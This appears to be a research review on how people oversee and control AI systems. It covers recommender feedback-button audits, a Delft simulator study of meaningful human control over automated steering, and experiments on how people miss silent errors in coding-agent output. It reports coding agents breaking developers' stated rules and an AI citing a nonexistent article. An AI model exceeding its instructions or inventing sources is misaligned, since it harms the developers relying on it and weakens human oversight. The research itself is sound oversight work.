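Unfair outputs are harder to identify than errors such as a hotel booked for the wrong week. Langer and colleagues point out that researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. If an overseer rejects a shortlist of job applicants because it contains too few women, the rejection may count as a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another.

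Researchers also define a hit in different ways. *Beyond AI advice* counts accepting correct advice as a hit. Benk and Miller count spotting a theme that was present, whatever the AI recommended. Readers therefore have to check each study's definition before comparing results.

With only a few seeded errors, the hit rate is very imprecise. B caught 6 of 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%. A perfect hit rate is also a problem, because z(1) is infinite. Peh and colleagues describe a common correction that adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of faulty outputs, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5/11, or about 0.95. Researchers apply the same correction to false alarms. Peh and colleagues also recommend including statements that are surprising but true, because someone who rejects everything unusual would otherwise look like an excellent checker.

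The share of outputs that are faulty also affects how many faults people catch. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed more targets, and raised fewer false alarms, when targets were rarer. In one experiment they typically missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Some of this caution makes sense, since β* rises as faults become rarer. Because of this effect, a laboratory study in which half the outputs are faulty will probably overestimate how many faults the same people would catch at work.

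Despite these difficulties, signal detection can reveal effects that accuracy alone does not show. Benk and Miller found no significant difference in sensitivity between groups with and without AI help, but recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34, meaning that people needed less evidence before they said a theme was present. People who had only tools for exploring the evidence did not differ significantly from people with no AI. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

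Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", which seems too strong. People without AI were already very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a criterion of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved them towards a neutral cutoff. Whether that made their decisions worse depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which the experiment did not specify. The experiment does show that an interface can change the kinds of mistakes people make without changing the number.

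### Testing whether the control works at all

Even an excellent overseer can't correct a system by pressing a button that has no effect. Recommender systems, which choose what people see in a feed, offer many buttons meant to influence those choices, and outsiders have tested several of them. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) reports on a study of YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers, probably the largest independent experiment on YouTube at the time.

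Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes a study in which volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to five groups. In four groups, the button triggered one of YouTube's own controls in the background. In the fifth, the baseline, it sent nothing to YouTube.

Research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each made up of a rejected video and a later recommendation, and marked a pair as bad if the two were too similar. Mozilla then calculated the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented:

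| YouTube control | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants and reported that people felt the controls did not change their recommendations. They slightly underestimated the controls, unlike the people who wrongly thought random feed settings had an influence. Bad pairs were fairly rare to begin with, at about 2.3% in the group whose button sent nothing. But every new recommendation forms a pair with each video a person has rejected, so someone who had rejected many videos could see unwanted ones more often than that figure suggests.

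Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) got a very different result for one of these buttons in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or left-wing politics, and then repeatedly tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. None of the methods they tested significantly reduced the topic's recommendations beside a playing video.

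Both results can be right. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly on a single topic and did nothing in between to suggest that they still liked it. Mozilla's volunteers rejected videos on many subjects and may have kept watching similar ones. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside videos, where the buttons had less effect. Liu and colleagues therefore measured something close to authority, meaning what the button can do for a persistent user, while Mozilla came closer to measuring the effective control people have in ordinary use.

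People also have to find the feedback button. In a survey of 300 American adults, Liu and colleagues found that 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed. Mozilla tested the effect of convenience by hiding its own one-click button from some volunteers. Those who could see it gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who could not. The difference was not statistically significant, because a few people gave a lot of feedback. Among people who had given feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant.

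In a later audit of TikTok's main feed, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, so that they could treat accounts with the same past differently. In a first test with cooking videos, these videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them (a 47.5% reduction), and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested" (an 84.4% reduction). The 4.75% share was not significantly different from the share on an account with no history of watching cooking videos.

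Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting their topic and began watching it again. In 11 of the 15 experiments, the topic became more common for accounts that had previously skipped it than for identical accounts that went on skipping. For accounts that had used "Not Interested", the same thing happened in 5 of 15. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. It may not be a fault in the button, because watching the videos again is a new sign of interest and some people do change their minds. It matters more for someone trying to give up betting who watches one video in a weak moment.

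Automated accounts are more persistent than people and follow only one interest at a time, so Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would get the same results. Companies also change their systems without notice. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date. Liu and colleagues collected their data in August 2022, so their figure of 88% is weak evidence of what YouTube's button does now.

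## Measuring meaningful human control in a driving simulator

Meaningful human control is a standard that covers responsibility as well as the ability to correct a system, since a person may be able to correct a system without anyone being properly responsible for what it does. The standard applies to a whole arrangement of people and machines, so it is much harder to measure than the effect of a feedback button. A team at Delft University of Technology tried to measure part of it by putting drivers in a simulated car that steered towards motorcyclists.

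### Tracking and tracing

The standard of meaningful human control comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Scholars and policy-makers largely agreed that people should keep such control over these weapons, but had no detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argued that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their everyday actions.

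Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a traveller tells a booking agent that their father is ill and they may have to cancel. An agent that tracks this reason starts choosing refundable rooms, and returns to cheaper ones when the father recovers. If its choices change only when a hotel chain pays a higher commission, it is tracking the chain's reasons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity.

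Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have. Someone who supervises an automated car without understanding the traffic rules lacks this understanding. If everyone else involved lacks it too, nobody can properly be held responsible for a crash.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a car in autonomous mode after the system mistook a large white truck for the sky. Tracking failed because the car did not respond to a fact that the driver and designers would all have wanted it to respond to. Whether tracing also failed depends on what the driver or someone at the manufacturer understood about this weakness, which we cannot determine from the crash alone.

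### Four properties and why they are hard to measure

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties from the two conditions to give engineers something more concrete. Each property poses its own measurement problems.

The system should have an explicit moral operational design domain and stay within it. Car makers use "operational design domain" to mean the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as certain roads and weather. The moral version also covers the conditions in which the system ought to work. For example, a hammer can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. Engineers can test whether a car stays on the permitted roads, but somebody first has to decide what to permit, and no experiment can settle a moral disagreement about that.

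People and AI should also have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of each other and of the situation. A researcher can ask a driver what the car is about to do, but it is harder to say how the car represents the driver, because a simple controller may not represent the driver at all.

Responsibility should be in proportion to a person's ability and authority to control the system. Checking this requires assessing both how much control the person has and what the law, an employer or the public holds them responsible for, and the two have no common unit.

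Finally, the AI's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Researchers can ask people whether they feel responsible, but to establish the links, researchers would have to follow decisions through a company, possibly years after somebody made them.

### Earlier attempts

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, proposed measures for teams of soldiers and machines. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, suggested three:

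- experienced control, which people report in questionnaires and interviews
- moral ability, meaning whether a decision-maker had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation
- values evaluation, which means asking team members afterwards whether the team's decisions were ethically appropriate

In an early trial, eight soldiers worked with unarmed, dog-shaped robots while walking on a treadmill through a virtual town just after an explosion. Several said control mattered but should not add to their workload by making them approve many of the robots' activities. They also felt less in control when they did not know what a robot was doing out of sight.

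The same group tested related measures in an experiment where 21 people played a doctor allocating scarce hospital beds during a pandemic (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers measured how much control people felt, how often decisions followed ethical guidelines, and how often decisions matched values each person had stated beforehand. People felt more engaged and followed the guidelines more closely when an AI advised them or took some of the patients than when it handled every patient on their instructions. The researchers warn that following guidelines is weak evidence of control, since a system may do so by coincidence.

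In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) asked five experts how to measure control over a firefighting robot that makes routine decisions itself and leaves moral ones to a person. One expert pointed out that a bad outcome does not always mean control was missing, because the person in control may have made a mistake.

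*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) describes a game that the researchers built next. Each of 72 players supervised two AI agents, one after the other, that searched burning offices for victims. The agents estimated how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. One agent left decisions it rated above 3.5 to the player, and the other left only those it rated above 5. Players could overrule either agent's choice of who should decide.

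The researchers converted five measures to a scale from 0 to 1: the control players experienced, their knowledge of the situation, their understanding of the agent, how appropriately they intervened, and their sense of moral responsibility. The lowest of the five became the player's score for meaningful human control. Scores were higher with the agent that left more decisions to players (p < 0.05), while the agents' explanations made no significant difference. Poor understanding of the agent was the most common reason for a low score, determining it in 39% of cases. Only about half the players noticed any difference between the agents, although one left 71% of decisions to them and the other 19%.

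Taking the lowest value makes sense if every component is necessary, since a strong sense of responsibility cannot make up for knowing nothing about the fire. But it treats 0.5 on a rating scale as equal to getting half of a set of factual questions right, and there is no particular reason they should be equal. It also hides the other four results, which is why the experts had advised looking at every component.

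### A car that steers towards a motorcyclist

The Delft study looked at continuous control, in which a person and a machine can turn the same wheel at once. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, recruited 13 men and 11 women aged 23 to 36, mostly from the university. Participants sat at a steering wheel that could push back against their hands and saw the road through a virtual-reality headset. The car was partly automated, so the driver had to supervise it and remained responsible.

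Each trial covered about 1.4 kilometres of a two-way country road and took roughly 103 seconds. The car kept to 50 km/h, and drivers had no pedals. Other traffic moved at 40 km/h, so drivers repeatedly had to pull into the opposite lane to overtake while avoiding oncoming vehicles.

After practising, everyone drove one trial manually and eight with automated steering, in random order. Four used haptic shared control (called shared steering here), in which the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time. The other four used traded control, or alternating control, in which only one steers at a time. In those trials, a light turn of the wheel, above 0.2 newton metres, switched the automation off completely. Once the driver's force had stayed below that level for more than a second, the automation gradually took over again.

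The automation followed a recorded path that did not adapt to the driver. In each automated trial, this path crossed a motorcyclist's, as if the car had failed to detect the motorcyclist. The car gave no warning and would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. The motorcyclist's position varied between trials, so drivers could not learn where to expect the danger.

However, participants knew to expect danger. They had been told that the system might detect objects wrongly and cause a collision, and every automated trial contained a failure. As with frequent seeded errors, this probably made them more alert than usual, so their reaction times may not reflect ordinary driving.

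After each automated trial, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five of them corresponded to the four properties:

| Property | What drivers rated |
|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Nothing, because it was the same in both modes |
| Compatible representations | Whether the car understood their intentions; whether they understood the car; whether they were working together |
| Ability and authority | Whether they had sufficient control |
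| Links to a responsible person | Whether they felt responsible for the driving |

The other two statements were about safety and trust. George and colleagues used single items to keep the questionnaire short, and they say these cover only isolated aspects of the properties. Their item on control also covers only part of the original third property, because it does not compare drivers' control with their responsibility.

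### Results from the steering wheel

The researchers calculated eight behavioural measures and predicted how each would differ between the two modes. Four predictions were correct:

| Measure | Prediction for shared steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure began | Shorter | Confirmed |
| Greatest force on the wheel | Lower | Confirmed |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | Confirmed |
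| Number of takeovers | Higher | Confirmed |
| Conflict between driver's and automation's steering | Lower | No clear difference |
| Steering reversals per second | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | Lower | No clear difference |
| Distance from the recorded path | Greater | No clear difference |

"Time to collision" is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, so a longer time means a safer encounter. The largest differences were in takeovers and reaction times, at about 1.4 and 1.3 standard deviations. But George and colleagues had to define both measures differently in the two modes, so some of the difference may come from the definitions. For example, a takeover meant switching the automation off under alternating control, but beginning to push against it under shared steering. The results for steering force and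 time to collision do not have this problem, though the difference in time to collision was fairly small (0.35 standard deviations, p = 0.03).

George and colleagues also predicted 15 relationships between drivers' behaviour and their ratings, and confirmed only one. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (slope β = −0.34, p = 0.001).

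One other relationship was statistically significant, but it ran opposite to the prediction. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported a stronger sense of sufficient control (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). If none of the 15 relationships existed and the tests were independent, at least one would still reach significance more than half the time. A strict correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 15, which gives about 0.003. The steering conflict result meets this threshold but the reaction time result does not, so the latter needs repeating before anyone relies on it. With only 24 drivers, the study may also have missed real relationships.

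If slow reactions do go with a feeling of control, complacency is an obvious explanation, since people who feel in control may watch less closely. George and colleagues doubt this because shared steering had both higher ratings for control and faster reactions. This objection is weak because their analysis already accounted for the mode. Drivers could react faster overall with shared steering and still, within each mode, react more slowly when they felt more in control. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make people more aware of controlling the car. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, but either way a high rating for control would be a poor sign that the driver was ready to act.

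### What drivers felt and wrote

George and colleagues did not predict how ratings would differ between the modes or correct these comparisons for the number of tests. Drivers gave shared steering higher ratings for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. Their ratings of whether the car understood them did not clearly differ between the modes, and they felt highly responsible in both.

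Drivers felt more in control when they shared the steering with the automation, even though alternating control gave them complete authority over the steering as soon as they turned the wheel slightly. During shared steering, the automation remained active throughout. The drivers' written answers help to explain their higher rating for shared control.

After the last trial, drivers described situations in which they had experienced each feeling they rated, and situations in which they had not. They liked having continuous access to the steering and being able to override the automation easily. Several wrote that it took effort to readjust after the abrupt takeovers in alternating control, and one found the forces in that mode more invasive. In both modes, drivers felt they were losing control when the wheel pushed against what they meant to do. A gentle push could be helpful, because they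 could tell from it what the car was about to do.

The drivers' comments on responsibility varied more. One described feeling responsible as a supervisor when control alternated and as a driver when steering was shared. Some felt less responsible on a quiet, straight road, or when their hands were off the wheel. One felt less responsible when shared steering seemed to force the car into a manoeuvre, while another felt more responsible because they did not trust the system. A design that made drivers trust the car more might therefore make some of them feel less responsible.

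In the first check of how these answers were coded, two researchers agreed on 38 of 57 factors, or 67%, but Cohen's kappa was −0.20, which is worse than chance. At least one of them had marked each factor as present, so they never agreed that a factor was absent. Because both marked most factors as present, the agreement expected by chance under kappa was about 72%. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.54. The researchers then discussed every disagreement and settled on 47 factors.

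George and colleagues draw three recommendations from the ratings and comments. Drivers should be able to intervene without effort. The car should communicate its intentions through the wheel, displays or sounds. It should also be clear who has authority at any moment, so that drivers stay suitably engaged.

The researchers also advise designers to look at individual moments, such as a push on the wheel while overtaking, because drivers mostly commented on these. Most of the behavioural measures covered a whole trial, which may be one reason so few matched the ratings.

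Following this advice could involve trade-offs. In an exploratory analysis, more steering conflict was associated with a stronger sense of control during shared steering (β = 0.39), but also with feeling less understood. Reducing conflict might therefore make drivers feel more understood but less in control. Similarly, drivers might feel more responsible if they had to intervene more often, but a car that needs more interventions is less safe.

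### From a driver's ratings to meaningful human control

A manufacturer whose car gets high marks from drivers on all five statements can conclude that the car is under meaningful human control only if the ratings reflect how the car and driver really interact, and if no one apart from the driver matters.

The simulated car's design is a good reason to doubt that ratings reflect the interaction. Drivers could feel that the car understood their intentions, yet it followed a recorded path and had no information about those intentions beyond the force on the wheel. George and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that careful tuning may be enough to make people feel understood. Such tuning could make a car more pleasant to drive, but a manufacturer could also use it to raise the score without making the car track the driver's reasons any better.

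The tracking condition can also be read as applying to the driver and the car together. When the driver steers away from the motorcyclist, together they respond to the driver's reason for avoiding a crash, even though the car alone would not. This reading is fair because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write about systems of humans and AI. On this reading, though, the time to collision is better evidence of tracking than any rating, because it shows what happened to the motorcyclist.

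A simulator could also test tracking more directly. Researchers could give some drivers a new reason to want a gentle ride, such as a passenger with an injured back, and see whether the car took bends more gently. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as a matter of degree, and the size of the change would be one measure of it. The Delft team could not do this because their car always followed the same path.

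For tracing, a simulator can help establish what drivers know and whether they have time to use that knowledge. Verhagen and colleagues quizzed their players about the agents, and researchers could similarly ask drivers which objects a car tends to miss. Drivers in the Delft study rated whether they understood the car's behaviour well enough and whether they felt responsible, but they were not tested on what they knew. The researchers had told them that they were responsible, so the high ratings for responsibility may mostly reflect that instruction.

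A high responsibility rating could even be a bad sign. George and colleagues note that drivers accepted responsibility although the system's limitations may have made it harder for them to fulfil it. If responsibility should be proportional to ability, then a driver's feeling of full responsibility for a crash they could not have prevented is evidence against meaningful human control. To detect this, researchers would have to compare each driver's sense of responsibility with what the driver could do.

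Considering only the driver can make human control seem weaker or stronger than it is. Tracing requires only one suitable person, who could be an engineer, so it may still be satisfied when the driver is confused. Tracking includes other people's reasons, so a well-informed driver is not enough. Engineers must find out how often the car overlooks motorcyclists. The manufacturer decides how to advertise the car and whether to keep records that let investigators trace a decision, and regulators decide whether to allow it on roads that motorcyclists use. Motorcyclists also have reasons, but nobody in the experiment represented them.

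George and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including that they studied only the driver and did not measure whether responsibility could be traced after a crash. They also write that perceived control does not show that the conditions for meaningful human control have been met, and they offer the results as preliminary evidence for their method. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that the exploratory results suggest shared steering "supports meaningful human control better". Their evidence is that drivers felt better about shared steering and, on some measures, responded better to one kind of failure.

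They also propose that manufacturers could submit such experiments as evidence when they seek approval for a car. This seems reasonable as evidence that drivers can take over easily, if regulators see the behavioural results along with the ratings. But in every automated trial the driver was right and the car was wrong, so the experiments did not test cases where the car is right, such as when it brakes for something in the driver's blind spot. An easy override could then let the driver cause a crash.

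## The same question studied by interview and by experiment

In the Delft simulator, drivers' comments helped explain their ratings, but both came from the same people after the same drives. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) collected the two kinds of evidence separately in *Looks Fine to Me*. They first interviewed people about times when they had stopped checking an AI's work properly, then ran an experiment on how such lapses happen and what ends them. The experiment confirmed only part of what the interviewees had said.

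### Twelve interviews and how they shaped the experiment

The 12 interviewees were students and working professionals who used generative AI regularly. In interviews of about half an hour, the researcher described someone who continues a task while hardly checking the AI's output, then asked whether this matched the interviewee's experience. That wording makes lapses in checking easier to admit but also invites agreement, so the interviews are better evidence of how these lapses happen than of how many people have them.

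Interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. They could also be busy without evaluating anything. One said even a long exchange might consist of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Another said an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things.

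The interviewees differed on whether they noticed their own lapses. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly", while another was well aware of it and called it a problem of discipline. According to the paper's abstract, users recognised their lapses only in retrospect, a stronger claim than these interviews support.

The interviews shaped the experiment in four ways:

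- People most readily described careless checking when they talked about programming, where researchers can also test objectively whether the result is correct. The experiment therefore used a coding agent.
- People often judged an agent's work by whether it visibly ran, so the researchers compared errors that caused a visible failure with errors that did not.
- The interviews left it unclear how long a failure keeps someone alert, so each participant did several tasks in a row.
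- People associated lapses with many different signs, from short prompts to slouching, so the researchers recorded outcomes, actions, gaze, bodily signals and ratings.

### Six tasks with an unreliable agent

The researchers analysed data from 36 people who knew at least basic Python. In each of six tasks, the agent wrote one function, such as one that adds up a member's charges and refunds. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it over, though the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

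Each participant met three situations twice:

- The agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- The code contained a silent error and still passed the checks.
- The code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

In the billing task, the silent error made the code ignore refunds. A participant could find the error by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Running the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal it.

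Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how thoroughly they had checked it and how confident they were that the final code met every requirement. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to find evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the seeded error.

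Behavioural oversight corresponds closely to exercised control. Effective oversight corresponds to effective control but covers less, because it leaves out false alarms, such as breaking code that was already correct. Perceived oversight corresponds only roughly to felt control, since someone who trusts the agent may be confident in the code without feeling in control. Authority did not vary, because everyone could test and change the code in the same ways.

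### Where checking broke down

The 36 participants had a total of 72 tasks with silent errors, and one task produced no usable data. The researchers tracked the other 71 through a series of stages. In the table, rows two to five each count only tasks that also reached the stage in the row above.

| Stage reached | All tasks (71) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 | 33 | 32 |
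| Checking relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Evidence that could reveal the error | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Error recognised | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Error resolved by this path | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Error resolved in all | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Participants resolved two further errors outside this path, apparently by reading and correcting the code directly.

In most of the 43 misses, the participant never produced evidence of the error. In 23, the participant made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In another six, the participant relied on the compulsory checks alone, and in five, the participant checked for a plausible risk unrelated to the error. In five more, the participant produced evidence of the error but did not realise what it meant. In the last four, the participant recognised the error but failed to fix it.

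Participants made at least one check in 92% of tasks, with no change between rounds, but they resolved 28% of the errors in the first round and 51% in the second. Counting checks alone would have missed this improvement, which came from targeting the checks better and interpreting their results better. The reason participants improved at this is less clear, because by the second round they had practised on three tasks and seen how they did, and many had learned that they had missed something.

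Participants' confidence poorly predicted their success. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the error, and seeing their first-round results barely lowered it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment where 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether or not they were right.

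Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, provided the researchers compared each participant's own ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants caught one silent error and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the error. Some may have felt thorough because they had found an error.

Tasks in which participants resolved the silent error took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time went to fixing the error, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking works better. Participants also caught the billing error most often, although that task took the least time.

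Gaze and bodily signals did not reliably indicate whether people resolved a silent error. Across all the silent-error tasks, people's eyes moved less often when they resolved the error, but among the 16 participants who had one success and one miss, some of the gaze differences disappeared and one reversed. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish successes from misses, and the pulse signal from the smart glasses was too noisy to use.

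### Whether a visible failure restores attention

The interviewee who came across the invented article said the failure had restored their attention. The experiment gives this some support. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between (p = 0.046). Perhaps one success is enough to make people relax again.

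This contrast rests on only 11 tasks from six people, so a few weak programmers could account for the result. The errors also varied widely in difficulty. Nine of the 12 people who had the billing error resolved it, but only 1 of 12 resolved an error that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Because different tasks came at different points in the sequence, a failure caused by a hard task could be mistaken for a lapse of attention.

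The researchers adjusted for each task's average difficulty, and the difference remained (p = 0.020), but only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups, so the adjustment depends largely on comparing different tasks. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent, implying 13 successes after a visible failure in one place and 14 in another. If the extra success belonged to the smaller group, the contrast would be 12 of 24 against 2 of 11, and a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.14. Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the finding suggestive.

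In the overall comparison, participants resolved 39% of the silent errors that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. This seems to contradict the interviewee, but the comparison is also weak, because "before" meant earlier in the same round. Each participant met the three situations in the same order in both rounds, so half of the "before" tasks came in the second round, after the participant had already seen a visible failure in the first. If failures made people more careful for the rest of the session, this comparison would partly hide the effect.

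The interview is good evidence that a failure can restore someone's attention, at least as they remember it. The experiment adds the more precise hypothesis that this effect fades after a single success. To test that, researchers would need many more participants and would need to vary the gap between the failure and the silent error independently of the task.

### Other claims from the interviews

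The clearest finding shared by the two studies is that people can be active without evaluating. The interviewee who described long exchanges of "yes" and "no" showed how someone can be busy without thinking, and the 23 misses after generic checks show how often this happened in one set of tasks. In an interview after the experiment, one participant said they had mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. A log would record that as a request for verification, but the participant had left the agent to work out what might go wrong.

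Because the researchers had planted the errors, they could also identify misses that participants never noticed, which was not possible in the interviews. The high confidence ratings suggest that there were many such misses. The ratings do not show who had decided to check less, but one participant said afterwards that the tasks "felt low stakes", which suggests that some lapses were deliberate.

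Interviewees also said that repeated success made them careless. The experiment could not test this properly because four of the six tasks began with faulty code, so nobody had a long run of successes.

The experiment gave less support to the claim about physical signs of inattention, because the gaze and heart data were unreliable. However, one interviewee had described scrolling through YouTube while an agent worked, which people are unlikely to do in a laboratory when they know their glasses are recording them. The experiment is therefore evidence against using subtle signs to detect poor checking, but it provides little evidence about obvious ones.

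### What each method can do

The differences between the two studies are typical of their methods. *Empirical Formal Methods* (2022), a guide to research in software engineering, describes a trade-off between internal validity, which is how sure researchers can be about what caused a result, and external validity, which is how far the result applies elsewhere. Experiments tend to have more internal validity, while case studies of real organisations tend to be more realistic, though their findings may apply only to the organisation studied. The guide describes a similar trade-off between depth and generality. A survey can reach many people, but its questions have to be simple and researchers can't follow up on a puzzling answer.

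| Method | Can discover | Can test | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Reasons, meanings and problems nobody expected | Whether a claim about everyone has exceptions | Lapses that people never noticed; how common something is | Coding long transcripts from few people |
| Observation | Workarounds and misunderstandings as they happen | Whether people can use a control in a given setting | Rare events; errors the observer cannot recognise | Hours of a researcher's time per participant |
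| Surveys | Little beyond what the questions cover | How widespread a reported experience is | Behaviour that people forget or prefer not to admit | Finding a representative sample |
| Logs of ordinary use | Patterns across thousands of sessions | Whether visible behaviour changes over time | Reasons; errors that nobody objected to | Gaining access and labelling the data |
| Experiments | Unexpected differences between conditions | Whether a particular change has an effect | Influences the researchers left out or held constant | Building tasks and recruiting enough people |

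Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews took about six hours of participants' time. The experiment required a purpose-built programming interface, six tasks with seeded errors, a pilot with six people and special recording equipment, but it had too few participants to determine how long a failure keeps someone alert. A team with little money may do better to interview first, to avoid building an expensive experiment around the wrong problem.

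Even a large set of logs can miss errors that developers don't mention. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They used an AI model to find 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had said or meant, and they counted an episode only if the developer objected or corrected the agent in the conversation. The count therefore leaves out faulty code that developers accepted or repaired without telling the agent.

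In a survey reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 99.1% of 116 respondents said they had at least once accepted AI-written code that later revealed a subtle bug. This suggests that silent errors also occur outside the laboratory. But this figure does not measure how often they occur, and respondents could report only the bugs that somebody had found.

### Artificial tasks

Social scientists use the term ecological validity for how well a study represents the real situation it is about. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (2023) summarises three parts of it. The setting should resemble the real one, the materials should resemble what people would encounter there, and the measurements should capture how people would respond there. Experiments on control can fall short on all three.

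In the coding experiment, participants completed single functions in minutes for a fictional organisation. They had no colleagues to ask and no customers whom a mistake could harm. The researchers had also chosen the agent, set it up and specified each task. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers begin their oversight during configuration and planning, so participants who control an agent mainly by choosing its tasks carefully could not show that skill in the experiment.

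The seeded errors also cover only one kind of problem. In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, the agent broke a rule the developer had stated in about 38% of episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and wrote faulty code in 18%. (An episode could fall into more than one category.) Faulty code may be more common than this suggests, because the session logs contain only problems that someone noticed, and faulty code is easier to overlook than a broken rule. Even so, an experiment with faulty functions provides little evidence about whether people notice when an agent exceeds its instructions.

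Other experiments have similar weaknesses. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Novices are suitable participants for a study of holiday bookings, but they are a poor substitute for radiologists, who know much more about the task and have more to lose by getting it wrong.

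### Unrealistic error rates

The agent's first version was wrong in two thirds of the coding tasks. Such a high error rate saves researchers time, because they learn nothing about missed errors from correct output. But studies of data labelling have found that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured this effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they inserted 100 breast X-rays, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Cancers remained rare, rising from about 0.3% to 1% of the X-rays read. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 X-rays in one laboratory session and missed an average of 12% of the cancers.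 Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. In the laboratory, for instance, the radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, so the rarity of cancers remains the most likely explanation. Even if other differences contributed, a laboratory test would have greatly overstated how well these radiologists did their work.

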